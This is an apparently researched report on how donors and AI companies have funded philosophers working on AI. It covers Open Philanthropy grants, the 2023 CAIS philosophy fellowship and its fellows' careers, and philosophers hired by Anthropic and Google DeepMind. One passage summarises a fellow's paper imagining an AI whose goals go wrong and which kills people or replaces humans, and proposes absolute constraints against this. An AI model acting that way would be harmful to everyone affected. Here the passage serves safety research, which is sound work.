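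The University of California, Berkeley, received $26,000 in October 2023 for a small workshop organised by the philosopher Wesley Holliday, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of California, Berkeley — AI Alignment Workshop*. The workshop brought together people who work on alignment and people who work on computational social choice, the study of methods, such as voting rules, for combining many people's preferences into one decision. The fields are connected because a system meant to follow human values needs a way to handle disagreement among people. The gift also paid for a co-organiser, Jobst Heitzig, to attend three machine learning conferences, but it did not fund a job.

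Fellowships go to individuals, and some are large enough to change what a person does for several years. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, runs AI2050, which supports researchers on what it regards as the hard problems of AI. At least two philosophers have held AI2050 early career fellowships, Atoosa Kasirzadeh at Carnegie Mellon and Raphaël Millière at Oxford.

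Kasirzadeh's project on value alignment combines philosophy with systems theory and game theory, and applies the results to large language models and related systems that also handle images or sound. Both her grant and its subject therefore belong to AI safety. The amount, length and spending rules are unconfirmed for both fellows, so it is unclear whether the money paid for time away from teaching, assistants or something else.

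The date of Kasirzadeh's award is slightly uncertain too. Her profile, Schmidt Sciences' *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, is headed 2023 but lists her as a 2024 fellow. The difference would matter if she joined Carnegie Mellon between those dates, because a university has more reason to hire someone who brings research money. The fellowship might then have helped her get a permanent post without paying for it. The profile gives her present job, which may not be the one she had when she won the award. She also works part-time for Google DeepMind, so she has had support from a donor, a company and a university.

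### What each award paid for

The table applies the second sorting rule to the awards above, leaving out Utah's and Aaronson's because they went to computer scientists.

| Award | Philosopher | Amount | Date | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, AI safety research | Tarsney, with Knox | $885,000 over two years | December 2024 | Research and field-building; possibly salaries |
| Texas, AHOI | Lederman, with Knox and Mahowald | Unconfirmed | Announced November 2025 | Work on alignment; possibly salaries; may be the same award |
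| Illinois, research | Levinstein | $80,000 | Unconfirmed | Research by an existing professor |
| Illinois, course | Levinstein | $58,141 | Unconfirmed | Teaching |
| Princeton, course | Elga and Baker | $27,555 | September 2022 | Teaching |
| Washington, course | Moore (department unconfirmed) | $15,524 | July 2022 | Teaching |
| Berkeley, workshop | Holliday | $26,000 | October 2023 | An event and conference travel |
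| AI2050 fellowship | Kasirzadeh | Unconfirmed | 2023 or 2024 | A research project; probably time |
| AI2050 fellowship | Millière | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; probably research time |

Only the Texas rows could include a full salary, and nobody has confirmed that they do. None of the nine rows meets the test for an additional post, but the grants may still have created some, because nobody has to publish the names of the people a grant employs. King's College London named Open Philanthropy in its advertisement for a postdoc in technical AI safety, so the funder's grants do create research jobs in computing. At Texas, the equivalent evidence would be an advertisement or a staff profile that mentions the grant.

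The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship much more clearly paid philosophers. It received most or all of a $1,433,000 grant in February 2023, which also covered a workshop and some competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. But the money went to a nonprofit and did not create jobs in philosophy departments.

### A small share of the money

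The six awards in the table with known amounts total about $1.09 million, four-fifths of which went to Tarsney and Knox's project. Some of the money went to computer science, so philosophers received less than this. Including the Center for AI Safety's full grant would bring the total to about $2.5 million.

These donors spend far more than that on AI safety, though no reliable yearly total is available. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) reports one grant of $36 million from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. That is about 33 times as much as the six awards combined.

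Coefficient Giving's overall spending is a poor comparison for philosophy funding because so much of it has nothing to do with AI. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) puts the total at more than $4 billion since 2014, including global health, biosecurity and other causes. Even $2.5 million is less than a tenth of one percent of that.

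A run of 25 consecutive awards in Open Philanthropy's grants list is more useful. They seem to date from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, and nearly all concern AI. They total about $29.6 million if Aaronson's grant, which has no amount in the list, was the $1,650,000 that Good Ventures records. The largest was $5.4 million for an AI governance initiative at Oxford, followed by $4.1 million for the research group Epoch AI and $3.6 million for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

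The gift for Tarsney and Knox was 3 percent of the total. It was the ninth largest of the 25 and well above the median of $615,000, so the funder did not treat the project as minor. It was also the only one known to have been led by a philosopher, although Oxford's initiative may well employ some. In a different batch, philosopher-led projects might have received nothing.

Philosophy gets a small share of the money for ordinary reasons. A philosopher needs a salary and some travel money, while a team that tests AI models also needs engineers and a lot of computing power. Most AI safety organisations do technical or policy work, and there are few philosophers for them to hire. The small share therefore doesn't show that donors think little of philosophy.

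Donors could have changed the philosophy job market cheaply. The six awards would pay for about twelve years of postdoctoral work at New York University's rates. Ten new two-year postdocs would cost about $1.8 million, or 5 percent of Redwood's grant, in a market that advertised roughly 80 AI jobs of every kind in 2025. There is little sign in the named grants that donors made a change of that size. Stan expects the next wave of AI safety money to depend on two AI companies' stock market listings. Even a small fraction of that money could pay for more philosophy posts than all the grants in the table.

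### What grant databases leave out

The largest gap is that a grant database lists institutions, not people. Longterm Wiki's copy has 2,625 grants from Coefficient Giving, with no field for the recipient's discipline. Searching the titles for "philosophy" would find the Washington course and the fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, but it would miss the grants to Princeton and Berkeley and the gift for Tarsney and Knox, titled "AI Safety Research". Finding those requires reading the descriptions or searching for the names of philosophers already known to work on AI, and searching by name favours well-known people.

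Grants to whole organisations are harder still to trace to individual philosophers. A research institute may use one award to employ several philosophers, whose names never appear in the database. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote to its course program that it funded the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which Greaves led at the time. Such grants, and those from the short-lived FTX Future Fund, may have funded jobs for more philosophers than all the awards in the table combined. They would also tend to pay salaries, whereas the awards that name individual philosophers mostly did not.

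The way funders classify grants also makes this money hard to total. Open Philanthropy lists the $885,000 for Texas under "Global Catastrophic Risks", while Good Ventures lists it under potential risks from advanced AI. The course at Illinois falls under a program to build the community of people working to reduce catastrophic risks. Adding up only the awards labelled as AI therefore misses some of the money for philosophers who work on AI, while adding up the whole catastrophic risk category brings in grants for work on pandemics.

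Grant amounts can change after the award. Good Ventures lists the Washington course grant at $16,500, the amount first announced, but Open Philanthropy revised it to $15,524 in April 2025, almost three years after the award. The difference may be money that the university didn't spend. Because of such revisions, totals compiled in different years may disagree even if nobody has made a mistake.

Other donors keep separate records. Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy advises donors and runs its own calls for applications. It is unconfirmed which philosophers have received their awards. Longview's fellowships on digital sentience are the most likely to have paid philosophers directly, because they offered salaries to named individuals. A philosopher who took one might never have held an advertised post, in which case the funding would not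 appear on PhilJobs or a university's staff list.

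## The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship of 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also paid philosophers directly, and their names are public. Its 2023 fellowship therefore offers the best chance to follow donor-funded philosophers from the award into their later careers.

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded CAIS and helped launch the fellowship. Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022), in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, invited philosophy PhD students and postdocs to work on conceptual problems in AI safety from January to August 2023. Each fellow would receive a $60,000 grant, a housing stipend and money for student fees. The grant alone came to $7,500 a month, compared with about $5,200 for a postdoc at New York University. The organisers expected fellows to work full-time in San Francisco and pursue any unrelated projects in their free time.

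The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) supported professors as well as students and postdocs through the program, according to its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of the fellows' drafts. At least three of the twelve fellows had faculty jobs at the time.

### Why CAIS wanted philosophers

The Center for AI Safety argued that the concepts of AI safety were still vague, as in most young fields, and that philosophers are particularly good at clarifying them. It named Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who had already helped to develop the field. According to its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, fellows were to find a confused idea in the safety literature, analyse it, and publish something that would help researchers and policymakers decide which risks to work on. One sample question was whether and how advanced AI could threaten humanity's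 existence.

For example, *Absolutist AI*, a paper by one of the fellows (Barrington 2023), proposed training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they might do. If a system concludes that killing a large number of people would produce the best outcome, it might have calculated correctly, but Barrington argues that its goals have more likely gone badly wrong, and a flat prohibition would prevent the killing in either case. The prohibition would also stop a system from replacing humans with a much larger number of other beings because it valued that outcome more.

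Philosophers have long argued about whether some acts are wrong whatever their results, so someone trained in ethics could contribute to this question without first becoming an engineer. But Barrington claims progress only "in principle". Whether developers can reliably train such a constraint into a system is an engineering question.

Some of the fellows wrote on topics in the philosophy of AI that were further from safety. Four of them argued in a paper that language models cannot replace human participants in research, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein wrote about whether AI systems could have wellbeing.

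CAIS first counted 18 papers "soon to be published". The Center for AI Safety (2023) raised the count to 21 in its review of the year, and it now claims more than 25. The news list on the fellowship's page, which ends in October 2023, had four journal articles and nine drafts. Two papers per fellow is a lot for seven months of philosophy, even allowing for co-authorship, but these are CAIS's own figures and don't measure quality.

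The fellows also organised workshops, and Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which had received more than 30 papers by the end of 2023. The issue may have done more for the field than the fellows' own papers, because it gave philosophers elsewhere a place to publish on AI safety in a journal that hiring committees respect. It is unclear how many of the papers came from people with no connection to CAIS.

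### The grant and the exit

The $1,433,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in February 2023 also covered a workshop on adversarial robustness (the ability of AI systems to withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference.

The grant comes to about $119,400 for each of the twelve fellows, but the actual amount spent per fellow was lower because the grant also covered the workshop and the prizes. If every fellow received the advertised $60,000, those payments used $720,000, about half the grant. Housing is harder to estimate. At an assumed $3,000 a month for eight months, it would have brought the cost to $84,000 per fellow, or about $1 million in all, leaving around $425,000 for student fees, guest speakers, staff, the workshop and the prizes. CAIS may also have added money from its general funds.

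The $1,433,000 spent on the fellowship paid for seven years of research time in total, with twelve people working seven months each. As an endowment with the average payout, it would have produced about $70,000 a year, roughly 70 percent of the cost of one assistant professorship.

In the 2023 discussion on Daily Nous, Patrick Lin asked whether CAIS was still solvent, because he thought it had depended mainly on the FTX Future Fund, which cancelled most of its grants after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. William D'Alessandro, one of the fellows, replied that Open Philanthropy "came forward to fund the fellowship after the FTX collapse". He called the fellowship "extremely enlightening and productive".

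D'Alessandro was a participant, not a staff member, but the dates support his account. CAIS announced the fellowship two months before FTX collapsed, and Open Philanthropy's award came a month after the fellows were due to start. The award also paid for prizes at a conference that had already taken place, which makes sense if Open Philanthropy was filling a funding gap. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, from Open Philanthropy, lists a $5,160,000 grant dated November 2022, which CAIS could have drawn on in the meantime.

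The fellowships are the clearest example so far of posts that would not have existed without outside money. No university had planned to create them, and CAIS relied on donors. Without money from Open Philanthropy or another funder, the fellows would probably have spent those months on other research, in other jobs or looking for work.

The organisers had hoped to repeat the program the following year if the first round went well. D'Alessandro understood in late 2023 that there would be no second round in the foreseeable future, though he did not know whether money was the reason. In October 2023, two months after the fellowship ended, Open Philanthropy recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to CAIS, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. An exit grant is a funder's final payment, which gives an organisation time to find other supporters. This one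 was for about a year of operations and was less than half the size of the general grant CAIS had received in April.

CAIS considered the fellowship a success but did not run a second round. A lack of money is a plausible explanation, since a second fellowship at the same price would have used about three-quarters of the exit grant. Or CAIS may have preferred to spend its time on other work, such as the computing cluster it ran for safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's reason for ending its support is unconfirmed.

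### The twelve fellows

The table gives each fellow's position before and during the 2023 CAIS fellowship, not counting the fellowship itself, and the latest one known. "Unconfirmed" means that no reliable record of the post was found, though the person may well have a job.

| Fellow | Before | During, besides CAIS | After, up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark, from 2019 | Same post | On the Rutgers–Newark faculty |
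| Nathaniel Sharadin | Unconfirmed | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | Unconfirmed |
| Nick Laskowski | Unconfirmed | Probably the University of Maryland | Assistant professor, University of Maryland |
| Simon Goldstein | Lingnan University, then Australian Catholic University | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | Associate professor, University of Hong Kong, by 2024 |
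| J. Dmitri Gallow | New York University, Pittsburgh and the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| William D'Alessandro | Postdoc, Munich, from 2020 | Munich post ended in 2023 | Postdoc, University of Oxford |
| Elliott Thornley | Doctoral student, Oxford, to 2022 | None known | Postdoc, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford, from 2023 |
| Robert Long | PhD, New York University; research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute | None known | Executive director, Eleos AI |
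| Frank Hong | PhD, University of Southern California | Incoming postdoc, University of Hong Kong | Postdoc, University of Hong Kong |
| Jacqueline Harding | PhD student, Stanford | Same | PhD student in 2025, due to finish in 2026 |
| Harry Lloyd | PhD student, Yale | Same | Unconfirmed |
| Mitchell Barrington | PhD student, Michigan | Same | Unconfirmed |

The fellowship did not get Kirk-Giannini his job, since he joined the Rutgers University–Newark faculty in 2019. The university traces his interest in AI to graduate school, so the fellowship did not introduce him to the subject, but it gave him time, colleagues and a journal issue to edit. Sharadin also already had his Hong Kong post, according to the Center for AI Safety. Laskowski spent six months in San Francisco in spring 2023, according to *Nick Laskowski*, a profile by MINT Lab, a research group in the philosophy of AI. He may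 have joined Maryland before or after that.

Goldstein was at Australian Catholic University during the fellowship, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein*, and had moved to Hong Kong by 2024. Lawfare's *Simon Goldstein* still listed him there in August 2026. His papers on AI probably helped him move, because he had worked mainly on philosophical logic before. However, he may have needed a new job anyway, because he had worked at Australian Catholic University's Dianoia Institute, which has since closed. He also already knew Hong Kong from his time at Lingnan. Gallow worked at Dianoia too, and MINT Lab's *J. Dimitri Gallow* lists him as a visiting fellow at CAIS but does not mention a later post.

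D'Alessandro went from Munich to CAIS and then to Oxford, where he became a Marie Skłodowska-Curie / UKRI postdoctoral fellow, according to MINT Lab's *William D'Alessandro*. UKRI is the British government's research funding body, so public money supported him after a private donor's grant ended. Before 2023 he wrote mostly about the philosophy of mathematics. His later work includes a paper with Lloyd and Sharadin, whom he knew from the fellowship, on language models and biological risk.

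Thornley also started a postdoc at Oxford in 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley*. His employer there, the Global Priorities Institute, received grants from Open Philanthropy, so the same donor may have helped to pay for both of his jobs. If so, the postdoc is an example of continued philanthropic support, not of a university taking over the cost. He had just completed his doctorate at Oxford and could easily have got the job without the San Francisco fellowship.

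The Center for AI Safety's *Frank Hong* describes Hong as an incoming postdoc, so he had his next job arranged before the fellowship ended. The AI&Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong still listed him in June 2026, but the entry was probably out of date because it also called him a current CAIS research fellow. Long left university employment, and Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* reports that he now runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. He had previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he studied AI sentience during the fellowship.

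The three students are the hardest to assess. Harding expected to finish a Stanford PhD in 2026 (*Harding CV*), so any effect of the fellowship on Harding's job search would only now begin to appear. Lloyd was a PhD student at Yale (Center for AI Safety, *Harry Lloyd*). Barrington was a PhD student at Michigan but also listed the University of Southern California as an affiliation on *Absolutist AI*. Their later posts are unconfirmed.

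### Whether the fellowship led to jobs

Four fellows, Goldstein, D'Alessandro, Thornley and Hong, took up new academic posts during or soon after the fellowship. Goldstein was already an associate professor when he moved, and the other three posts were temporary. Long went on to lead a nonprofit. Nobody is known to have gone from the fellowship to a first tenure-track job, though Laskowski could have done so if he joined Maryland afterwards.

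D'Alessandro, Thornley, Hong and Long, the four fellows who already had doctorates but no faculty post, all found further research work. They are the most encouraging group, but with only four people the result could be due to chance. If 70 percent of similar philosophers would have found such work without the fellowship, all members of a group of four would have done so about a quarter of the time.

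CAIS also chose people who were likely to do well. Before the fellowship began, Thornley had published in *Analysis* and D'Alessandro in *Philosophers' Imprint*, both respected journals. Hiring committees in 2024 might have been just as impressed by Thornley and D'Alessandro if the two had spent 2023 elsewhere.

The best comparison group for judging the fellowship's effect on employment would be the applicants whom CAIS interviewed and narrowly rejected, because they would resemble the fellows in ability and interest in AI. If most of them also had research jobs by 2026, the fellowship probably made little difference. CAIS has not published such a comparison. With a dozen fellows, it could detect only a large effect, but it would still be more informative than the fellows' careers alone.

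The fellows' careers are better evidence that the fellowship changed what some people studied. D'Alessandro and Goldstein both came from other parts of philosophy and continued to work on AI after 2023. They might have moved to AI anyway, since ChatGPT had appeared only weeks before the fellowship started and many philosophers were turning to the subject. Still, the fellowship gave them seven months of paid time, which people need to learn a new field and few universities offer.

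The fellowship may also have helped through the contacts it provided. Eight of the thirteen guest speakers were professors of philosophy or ethics at universities such as Yale, Oxford and Princeton, and meeting them could benefit a younger philosopher for years. Contacts among the fellows may have mattered too. Sharadin was already at the University of Hong Kong, and Hong and Goldstein both had posts there by 2024. This could easily be a coincidence, since Hong's job was arranged early and Goldstein had his own links to the city.

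### The 2026 fellowship

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later ran the AI and Society Fellowship, which was aimed at scholars in economics, law, international relations and neighbouring disciplines rather than philosophers. It brought fellows to San Francisco from 1 June to 21 August 2026. CAIS said it was building on the success of the "similarly sized" philosophy fellowship. The fellows included Christian Turner, an associate professor of law, whose selection the University of Georgia School of Law announced in *Turner, Christian*.

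A philosopher could perhaps have applied under "adjacent disciplines", and CAIS did not require prior AI research. But the subjects were the distribution of wealth and power, the oversight of AI developers and competition between states, and CAIS asked for work that could produce results within three to six months. It said that some of the most important insights would come from people trained to think about markets, legal systems and international politics, much as it had argued for philosophers in 2022.

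The 2026 fellows received a $25,000 stipend, according to Granted AI, whose listings are second-hand. That is about $9,300 a month, compared with $7,500 for the 2023 philosophy fellows. But the philosophers had a separate housing stipend, while CAIS expected the 2026 fellows to pay their own relocation costs apart from flights. In 2026, Daily Nous was unsure whether CAIS still employed any philosophers.

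## AI companies as funders and employers of philosophers

Daily Nous raised its doubt about CAIS in a list of philosophers who work for AI companies and related organisations. Most of them work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or for Google DeepMind. Press reports often fail to distinguish this kind of hiring from company gifts to universities for research on AI ethics. A gift can pay for an academic post, while a job at a company adds none and may take a philosopher out of one.

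Google once gave Henry Shevlin of Cambridge $50,000 for research on AI, empathy and relationships between people and AI systems, according to his CV (Shevlin 2026). In 2026 he joined Google DeepMind as a staff philosopher, though there is no sign that the gift led to the job.

### What companies have given universities

Google has paid for research on the ethics of technology since 2005. It gave Oxford at least £17 million during the 2010s. Most of the money went to technical research, although Google's parent company, Alphabet, also funded work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. The institute belongs to the university's social sciences division but has employed philosophers, so some of the money could have supported philosophical work without involving the philosophy faculty.

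The best-known gift came from Facebook, which in January 2019 promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to set up an institute for ethics in AI. The university appointed Christoph Lütge, already its professor of business ethics, as director, so the gift did not create his professorship. It probably paid for researchers on fixed-term contracts, but how many there were, and how many were philosophers, is unconfirmed. At the American endowment prices used earlier, $7.5 million would have endowed three assistant professorships, with more than $1 million left over.

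Facebook and the university described the institute as independent, meaning that its researchers could reach their own conclusions. Facebook may still have been able to stop funding the institute if it disliked the results, but the contract terms are unconfirmed.

OpenAI funded a project at Duke University led by the moral philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who was already a professor there. Press reports in November 2024 described a three-year, $1 million grant for research on "making moral AI", ending in 2025. That is about $333,000 a year, enough for three postdocs at New York University's rates, but part of it may have paid for other research costs. It is unconfirmed whether any of it paid a philosopher's salary. Sinnott-Armstrong told a reporter that he would not be able to talk about the work, which may have been a condition of the grant or just caution about unfinished results.

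| Company | University | Amount | When | What it paid for | Tenure-track post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Alphabet | Oxford | At least £17 million | 2010s | Mostly technical research; some AI ethics | None known |
| Facebook | Technical University of Munich | $7.5 million over five years | From 2019 | An institute for ethics in AI | None known |
| OpenAI | Duke | $1 million over three years | To 2025 | Research on moral AI | None known |
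| Google | Cambridge (Shevlin) | $50,000 | Unconfirmed | Research by someone already employed | None |

Even the Facebook gift was too short to fund a tenure-track post on the American model. A new assistant professor can wait six years for a tenure decision, so the university would have had to take over the salary before deciding whether to keep the person. The Google gift to Shevlin would not have covered one New York University postdoc for a year. Companies could afford to endow professorships, but none of these four gifts is known to have done so.

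There are certainly more cases. Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender wrote in *Time for Philosophy's COI [conflict of interest] Policies to Grow Up* (2026) that large technology companies now sponsor a lot of research in AI ethics and neighbouring fields through labs, centres, fellowships and consulting. O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, told the journal *Science* that links between philosophy and industry had become much closer in the last five years (reprinted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). They gave no total.

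They say records are lacking because private money was rare in philosophy until recently, so the field never developed disclosure rules as medicine did. They therefore wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors declare industry ties. It had about 170 signatures in early July 2026, and an editor at *The Journal of Philosophy* said the journal would consider the proposal before reopening submissions. If journals adopt it, some of the unknown funders of postdocs in AI will be disclosed, at least when the postdocs publish.

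Companies also pay philosophers for work alongside their university jobs, though this doesn't create academic posts. David Kinney was a visiting researcher at Google from October 2023 to December 2024 while he worked at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis. Samuel Elgin wrote in a comment on the Daily Nous list that, as a consultant, he gives a program a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and writes an assessment for the company.

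### Philosophers on company payrolls

The table covers the philosophers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind whom Daily Nous listed in March 2026, and two later additions, Shevlin and Harvey Lederman. "Unconfirmed" again means no reliable record was found.

| Philosopher | Company | Work there | Previous main job | Left an academic post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda Askell | Anthropic, since 2021 | Claude's character | OpenAI | No |
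| Joe Carlsmith | Anthropic, since November 2025 | Claude's character | Open Philanthropy | No |
| Ben Levinstein | Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Associate professor, Illinois | Yes, in fall 2026 |
| Harvey Lederman | Anthropic, announced July 2026 | Alignment and Claude's character | Professor, University of Texas at Austin | Not entirely; he still teaches |
| Jackson Kernion | Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
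| Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind | AI ethics and alignment | Taught at Oxford | Probably |
| Henry Shevlin | Google DeepMind, from May 2026 | Machine consciousness and human-AI relationships | Associate director of a Cambridge research centre | No, kept it part-time |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Google DeepMind, part-time | Unconfirmed | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | No |
| Adam Bales, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas | Google DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

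Levinstein is the only person in the table who clearly left a tenured post. He had been on leave at Anthropic and decided not to return to Illinois, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Brian Leiter asked whether Levinstein was the first tenured philosopher to leave a university for an AI company. One reader suggested Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's internal university in about 2014, though Apple was hardly an AI company then. Another named Lisa Miracchi Titus, who works on AI policy at Meta, and said she had left a tenured post at the University of Denver. Frances Egan, commenting at Daily Nous, said the tenured post was at the University of Pennsylvania. Both could be right if Titus held the two posts in turn.

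Lederman accepted a senior offer from New York University for 2026–27, according to Leiter Reports' *Lederman from Texas to NYU* (2025). A year later he announced that he was joining Anthropic and would continue the teaching he was already doing in New York. The University of Texas at Austin's staff page, *Harvey Lederman*, still listed him as a professor in September 2026. He may therefore have a company job and ties to two universities, at least on paper.

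Gabriel's rank at Oxford is also uncertain. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) calls him a former Oxford professor. Afisha Daily, a Russian outlet summarising a Business Insider report, says only that he taught moral and political philosophy there, which could describe a fixed-term lecturer.

Shevlin's title at Google DeepMind is "Philosopher". He wrote on LinkedIn that he would also work on readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. He told NDTV nothing more for its article *Google DeepMind Just Hired An Actual Philosopher*. His longer CV lists his Google and Cambridge jobs side by side.

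The companies have published little about this hiring. The University of York's website quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the company had "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers, but he gave no number. Most of what is known about the jobs comes from the people who hold them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that he would help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec". The constitution sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model. Askell led work on the latest version, a 78-page document published on 21 January 2026.

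### Whether departments are losing many people

The main dispute about scale began with a June 2026 *Economist* article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*. In it, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, called the departures from philosophy departments a "haemorrhaging" and said that students were getting job offers before they graduated.

Leiter called this "obviously nonsense" in the Leiter Reports post *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers*. He argued that there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs, even if a handful of people leave for AI companies. He also complained that nobody had produced figures on how many philosophers the companies were hiring.

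The surplus of PhDs does not answer Floridi's claim, which was about people leaving existing jobs. A department can lose its only specialist in AI while many PhDs elsewhere are looking for work. But only two philosophers, Levinstein and Titus, are confirmed to have given up tenured posts for AI companies in recent years. Even if the published lists miss nine out of ten such cases, the true number would be 20, equal to about 4 percent of the roughly 500 philosophy jobs advertised in 2025, and those departures would be spread over more than one year.

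Floridi's word is easier to defend if it refers only to philosophers of AI. Twenty departures would equal a quarter of the roughly 80 advertisements that mentioned AI in 2025. If Leiter is right that few philosophers have real expertise in AI, losing a handful of them could badly hurt the field without visibly affecting philosophy as a whole. But nobody has counted the departures from either, and Floridi offered no figures.

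Aaron Kagan criticized the press coverage on different grounds in July 2026. *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* examines the popular idea that AI has opened a new career path for people trained in philosophy. Daily Nous, introducing the essay, called the picture more complicated and less clear than the articles suggest. Kagan has a PhD in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google and Meta.

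Good evidence supports his doubts. According to Afisha Daily's summary, recruiters told Business Insider that companies increasingly discuss hiring people with a background in philosophy, but that the vacancies are too few to show up in labour statistics. Brandon, who was about to finish a PhD in AI ethics and governance, commented under the Daily Nous list that most of the company jobs he found required hands-on programming, which he had not learned. His field is as close to the advertised need as a philosopher's can be, so philosophers in other fields will probably find these jobs harder to get.

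Some of the excitement also comes from mixing up different groups. *The Economist* reported that 5.1 percent of American philosophy graduates were unemployed in 2024, compared with 7 percent of computer science graduates. These figures cover people in every line of work and don't measure employment at AI companies. In a comment on Daily Nous' *NYT: “The Revenge of the Philosophy Major”*, Max DuBoff similarly complained that a *New York Times* article began as though it were about undergraduate majors and then discussed almost nobody without a doctorate.

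Consulting can also be mistaken for employment. Readers who added names in the comments under the Daily Nous list mentioned staff jobs alongside what Elgin called "light consultancy work". They also named people who have left philosophy for jobs that don't require a philosopher, including a lawyer at Anthropic and someone who models chip designs.

The career path is not entirely new. Cycorp, an American company that spent decades trying to write down common sense in formal logic, hired philosophers as "ontological engineers". Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, worked there for a year after his PhD and recalled that the company mainly wanted people who could put statements into predicate logic. Jon Curtis stayed for 20 years. Companies now hire philosophers for their views on ethics and minds as well as for their logic, and the best-paid jobs pay far more than a university does.

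### What company hiring does to university posts

Pay is the most obvious way companies can draw people out of universities. Senior specialists in AI ethics, safety and governance can earn $250,000 to $400,000 a year, according to Afisha Daily. That is about two and a half to four times the $105,407 average for full professors of philosophy at Middle Tennessee's peer universities. The comparison is a little unfair, because top philosophy departments pay more than that average and companies don't offer tenure.

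When a philosopher leaves, the effect on the number of posts depends on whether and how the university fills the job. Illinois could replace Levinstein with another philosopher of AI, which would add a listing on PhilJobs without increasing the number of posts. It could also give the job to a different field or leave it vacant. Levinstein had received money from Open Philanthropy to develop a course on AI alignment, and it is unclear who will teach it now.

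Several philosophers have avoided this choice by working for a company and a university at once. Part-time work lets a university keep a specialist it could not otherwise afford, but it leaves that person less time for students and colleagues. Philosophers can also return from industry to academic jobs, as Ashley Shew mentioned Pak-Hang Wong had done.

Companies may also raise student demand for philosophy, but the evidence so far consists of universities trying to attract students with news about the companies. York put Clark's advice to study philosophy above links to its postgraduate courses in the philosophy of AI. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* summarised the *Economist* article and then promoted a nine-week summer program that prepares graduate students in philosophy for "the skills that AI firms are demanding". A philosopher at the University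 of Guelph said his department had helped develop a master's degree in the ethics of AI explicitly to place graduates in jobs of this kind.

None of these universities has reported how many students came because of the companies. Existing staff may also run the new courses, as professors Kathleen Creel and John Basl do in the Northeastern program and Shevlin does in the Cambridge master's course in AI ethics.

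Administrators may well follow the news about companies hiring philosophers when they approve AI posts, as the philosophers quoted earlier believed, but the timing makes company hiring a poor explanation for most of the growth. AI's share of advertisements had already reached 16 percent in 2025, before Daily Nous published its list in March 2026 and *The Economist* and Observer ran their articles in June. Since departments usually need months to get a post approved, these reports could have influenced some searches in the fall of 2026 but none of the earlier ones. Administrators could have noticed Askell's work before then, but no one involved in approving a post has said so.

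In the summer of 2026, when coverage of AI companies hiring philosophers was at its height, the University of Dundee proposed to close its philosophy programme and make staff redundant. Oisín Keohane, who teaches philosophy at Dundee and whose own job was presumably at risk, argued in Times Higher Education on 17 July (*The AI era is exactly the wrong time*) that Silicon Valley's hiring spree was improving the prospects of philosophy graduates. A reader of the article asked how many Dundee graduates went to work on AI, and saw no necessary link between the two. The reader had a point, because a few famous jobs in San Francisco and London are a weak argument to an administrator who has to balance a budget in Scotland.

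### The ethics-washing objection

Some philosophers think that companies pay for ethics mainly to look responsible. Edward Harcourt, a philosopher and the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, defines ethics-washing in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) as appearing to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with a "meaningless kitemark", a British stamp of product quality.

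Harcourt's article is about ethical labels in general and does not accuse companies of hiring philosophers for show. Richard Russell Wood came closer to that charge in a comment on the Daily Nous list, where he worried that employing philosophers might just help companies win public acceptance for their products. Harcourt spends most of his article on the opposite danger, which he calls "us-washing". He thinks critics who treat AI as the villain avoid facing the human habits behind it, such as ordering shop staff to smile at customers. In his view, a serious AI ethics need not always oppose AI.

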